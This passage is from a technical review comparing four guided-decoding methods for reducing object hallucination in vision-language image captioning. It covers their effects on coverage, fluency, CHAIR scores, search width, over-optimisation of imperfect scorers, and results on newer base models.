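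VGD intervenes only where it suspects an error. At the threshold that accepts 90% of correct mentions, it leaves coverage almost unchanged for LLaVA-1.5 but lowers it by 12.8 points for Qwen2-VL-7B. Users can choose a looser threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, accepting 98% of correct mentions gives a coverage of 52.5%, higher than without guidance, but CHAIR is then 7.5%, hardly an improvement. Results for Qwen2-VL at thresholds looser than 90% would show whether a useful middle setting exists.

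None of the four papers reports MMStar results for guided decoding. MMStar would be a poor fit for these methods because each answer is a single letter. VGD would find no object name to check, so it would leave the answer unchanged. PSRD could write a caption first, as it does for yes/no questions, but in both cases details missing from the caption could mislead the model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues do use MMStar, but only to measure the effect of retraining the base model on VisVM's captions. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 38.0% for LLaVA-Next-7B and from 56.3% to 57.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Retraining on ordinary greedy captions gave 36.7% and 56.5%. The gains are small, but they suggest that training on the selected captions did not make the models worse at picking up visual detail.

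### Fluency

The four papers have no common measure of fluency. A language model compared PSRD's captions with M3ID's, not with the unguided model's. Human evaluators preferred VisVM's captions to those from greedy decoding in 75.8% of cases and the greedy captions in 18.8%, but clarity was only one of five criteria. Mañas and colleagues report caption length and no other measure of writing quality.

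Yang and colleagues compared VGD's short NoCaps captions with human ones. BLEU-4, which measures overlap in four-word sequences, fell from 39.7 without guidance to 39.0 at the 90% setting and 34.7 at the 70% setting. VCD scored 24.1. VGD's usual setting therefore does little damage to short captions, although BLEU-4 depends on content as well as fluency.

How each method intervenes also suggests how fluent its output will be. MRGD and VisVM only choose among sentences sampled normally from the base model, so their output should be about as fluent as any sampled text. PSRD forces less likely first words and may then subtract logits. VGD makes the model continue from words it wrote for a different object. If those words end in "with a", for example, "cushion" can follow, but "umbrella" would be ungrammatical. Such problems are probably rare, but the fluency of PSRD and VGD captions has not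 been compared directly with that of unguided captions, which would be easy to do.

### When a wider search finds the scorer's mistakes

More candidates give a search more chances to find a good sentence, but also a bad one that the scorer overrates. Researchers call the second effect over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Write a candidate's score as the sum of its true quality and the scorer's error:

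S = Q + E

The candidate with the highest score S tends to have high quality Q but also a large positive error E. If Q and E follow independent bell curves of equal width, error makes up half of the top candidate's lead over an average one, however many candidates there are. The top candidate's true quality still rises with the number of candidates, but only half as fast as its score.

Searching over more candidates can also make the text worse. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog without a cat, one candidate in 100 is a sentence such as "A dog and a cat rest among cushions on a sofa beside a lamp". The scorer might rank it highest because many of its words match the image. The probability that at least one such sentence appears among N candidates is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 5% for five candidates, 26% for 30 and 63% for 100. Once there are plenty of accurate candidates, further sampling mainly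 raises the chance of including such a sentence.

Wang, Xu and colleagues note in their survey that decoding has been studied much more in text-only models. Most of the evidence on over-optimisation also comes from those models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that choosing the best of N responses can worsen reward hacking, because a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

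*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tested this on film reviews, using a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 and a sentiment classifier in place of human preferences. Choosing the best of N became less reliable on hard prompts as N grew. In image description, a hard prompt would be a scene where nearly all of the base model's candidates are wrong. The model, the task and the artificial preferences are all very different from those in captioning, so the experiment supports the mechanism but not a particular limit on N.

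Best-of-N selection may also have only mild effects, because choosing the best of N samples can make any given text at most N times as probable as under the base model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of scoring candidates, argues on this basis that best-of-N selection stays close to the base model unless N grows exponentially.

That protection weakens when the choice is repeated at every sentence. Choosing among 30 candidates for each of five sentences can raise a caption's probability to as much as 30⁵, or about 24 million, times its original value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) makes the related point that, in text-only models, always following the highest score maximises reward but does not preserve the variety of the model's output, and with some scoring functions it does not find the best text.

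PSRD has a different weakness because it accepts any phrase that scores above a threshold. Suppose the reward model wrongly passes one false phrase in ten. If all the candidates for a difficult part of the image are false, a single attempt lets an error through 10% of the time, and five independent attempts do so 41% of the time. The attempts with contrastive decoding add further chances of error. However, the version of the search that stops at the first acceptable phrase does not look for the highest score, so it is less likely to select extreme mistakes.

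The published curves show no turning point so far:

| Method | Candidates tested | Hallucination as the search widens |
|---|---|---|
| PSRD | 1, 3 and 5 first tokens | CHAIR on AMBER falls from 8.3% to 3.9% |
| MRGD | 3, 5, 10 and 30 sentences | CHAIR on COCO falls throughout, to 4.5% |
| VisVM | 2, 4, 8 and 16 sentences | Response-level rate on COCO falls throughout |

For MRGD, a wider search also improves coverage at a given level of hallucination. VisVM's lead over CLIP-guided search grows with the number of candidates, which may mean that VisVM's scores have fewer errors for the search to exploit. VGD rewrites one mention at a time, so it has no comparable curve.

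These curves are reassuring only within the range they cover and for the errors they measure. A scorer could start to give higher scores to wrong colours or empty phrases without changing CHAIR. MRGD has a high CHAIR at w = 0, where it selects for coverage alone, which shows how badly the search can go wrong when the score leaves something out.

A better scorer should allow a wider search. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review of methods for text-only models, describes reward-guided decoding as highly dependent on the accuracy of the detailed reward model. MRGD's results on AMBER are consistent with this. With the untrained SigLIP model as its hallucination scorer, MRGD reaches 57.8% coverage with a CHAIR of 8.5%. With the trained PaliGemma, coverage is nearly the same, at 56.7%, but CHAIR falls to 3.2%.

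For VisVM, replacing CLIP with SigLIP as the source of training rewards made less difference. LLaVA-Next-7B's response-level rate on COCO fell from 26.2% to 25.6%, a difference of three captions out of 500, and coverage on AMBER rose from 66.8% to 67.5%.

### Newer base models

None of the four papers reports guided decoding with a base model from 2026. The relative reductions in CHAIR for the newer models they do include are:

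| Method and benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| PSRD (AMBER) | 50% | LLaVA-NeXT-7B 34% |
| MRGD, w = 1 (COCO) | 70% | Llama-3.2-Vision 25%, SmolVLM-2 29% |
| VisVM (COCO) | 19% | LLaVA-Next-7B 22%, LLaVA-OneVision-7B 33%, Qwen2-VL-7B 37% |
| VGD, 90% setting (COCO) | 37% | Qwen2-VL-7B 45% |

PSRD and MRGD become less effective with newer models, while VisVM and VGD do not. One plausible reason is that PSRD and MRGD reuse a scorer, and a scorer trained on LLaVA-1.5's obvious mistakes may miss the subtler ones of a later model. VisVM and VGD train a new scorer for each base model, VisVM on that model's captions and VGD on its mistakes.

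The results of this comparison may have other explanations, such as the lower sampling temperature that Mañas and colleagues used for the newer models. VisVM's reduction for LLaVA-1.5 is also small, so it had more room to increase. Training PSRD's or MRGD's scorer on a newer model's errors would test the original explanation directly. The one attempt with PSRD, which used LLaVA-NeXT-7B as the teacher, brought no substantial gain.

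The most recent evidence comes from other methods. HaloProbe, which also trains a detector for each model, helped Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, while ordinary VCD made recent versions of both worse. Good results with LLaVA-1.5 therefore don't guarantee good results with a current model, and a method that needs a separate scorer for each model needs a new one with every release.

### Attributes, counts and relations

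CHAIR, coverage and the response-level rate concern only whether an object is present, although Fazli and colleagues say AMBER's response-level rate also includes errors in attributes and relations.

These metrics miss counting errors like those in one of MRGD's published captions. The photograph shows an autumn hillside by a river with a boat. At w = 0.5, the caption mentions a boat, then two boats and then another one further back. Mañas and colleagues mark the additional boats as errors, but every mention would be correct under CHAIR because the photograph contains a boat. Mañas and colleagues name attributes, counts, spatial relations and negation as subjects for future work.

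The four scorers differ in how likely they are to catch such errors. MRGD's reward model was trained partly on human corrections and on captions with small changes to attributes and relations, so it may have learned to recognise some of these errors. PSRD's CLIP student and VisVM, which learns from CLIP similarity, are less likely to catch them, and VGD checks only object names.

Existing results do not show how much these differences matter. PSRD and VisVM both do better than the unguided model on MMHal-Bench, but the benchmark has too few questions of each kind to measure each type of error separately. PSRD's 81.2% accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions combines objects, attributes and relations. Separate figures for the three would be the easiest missing result to add, since AMBER already labels its questions by type.
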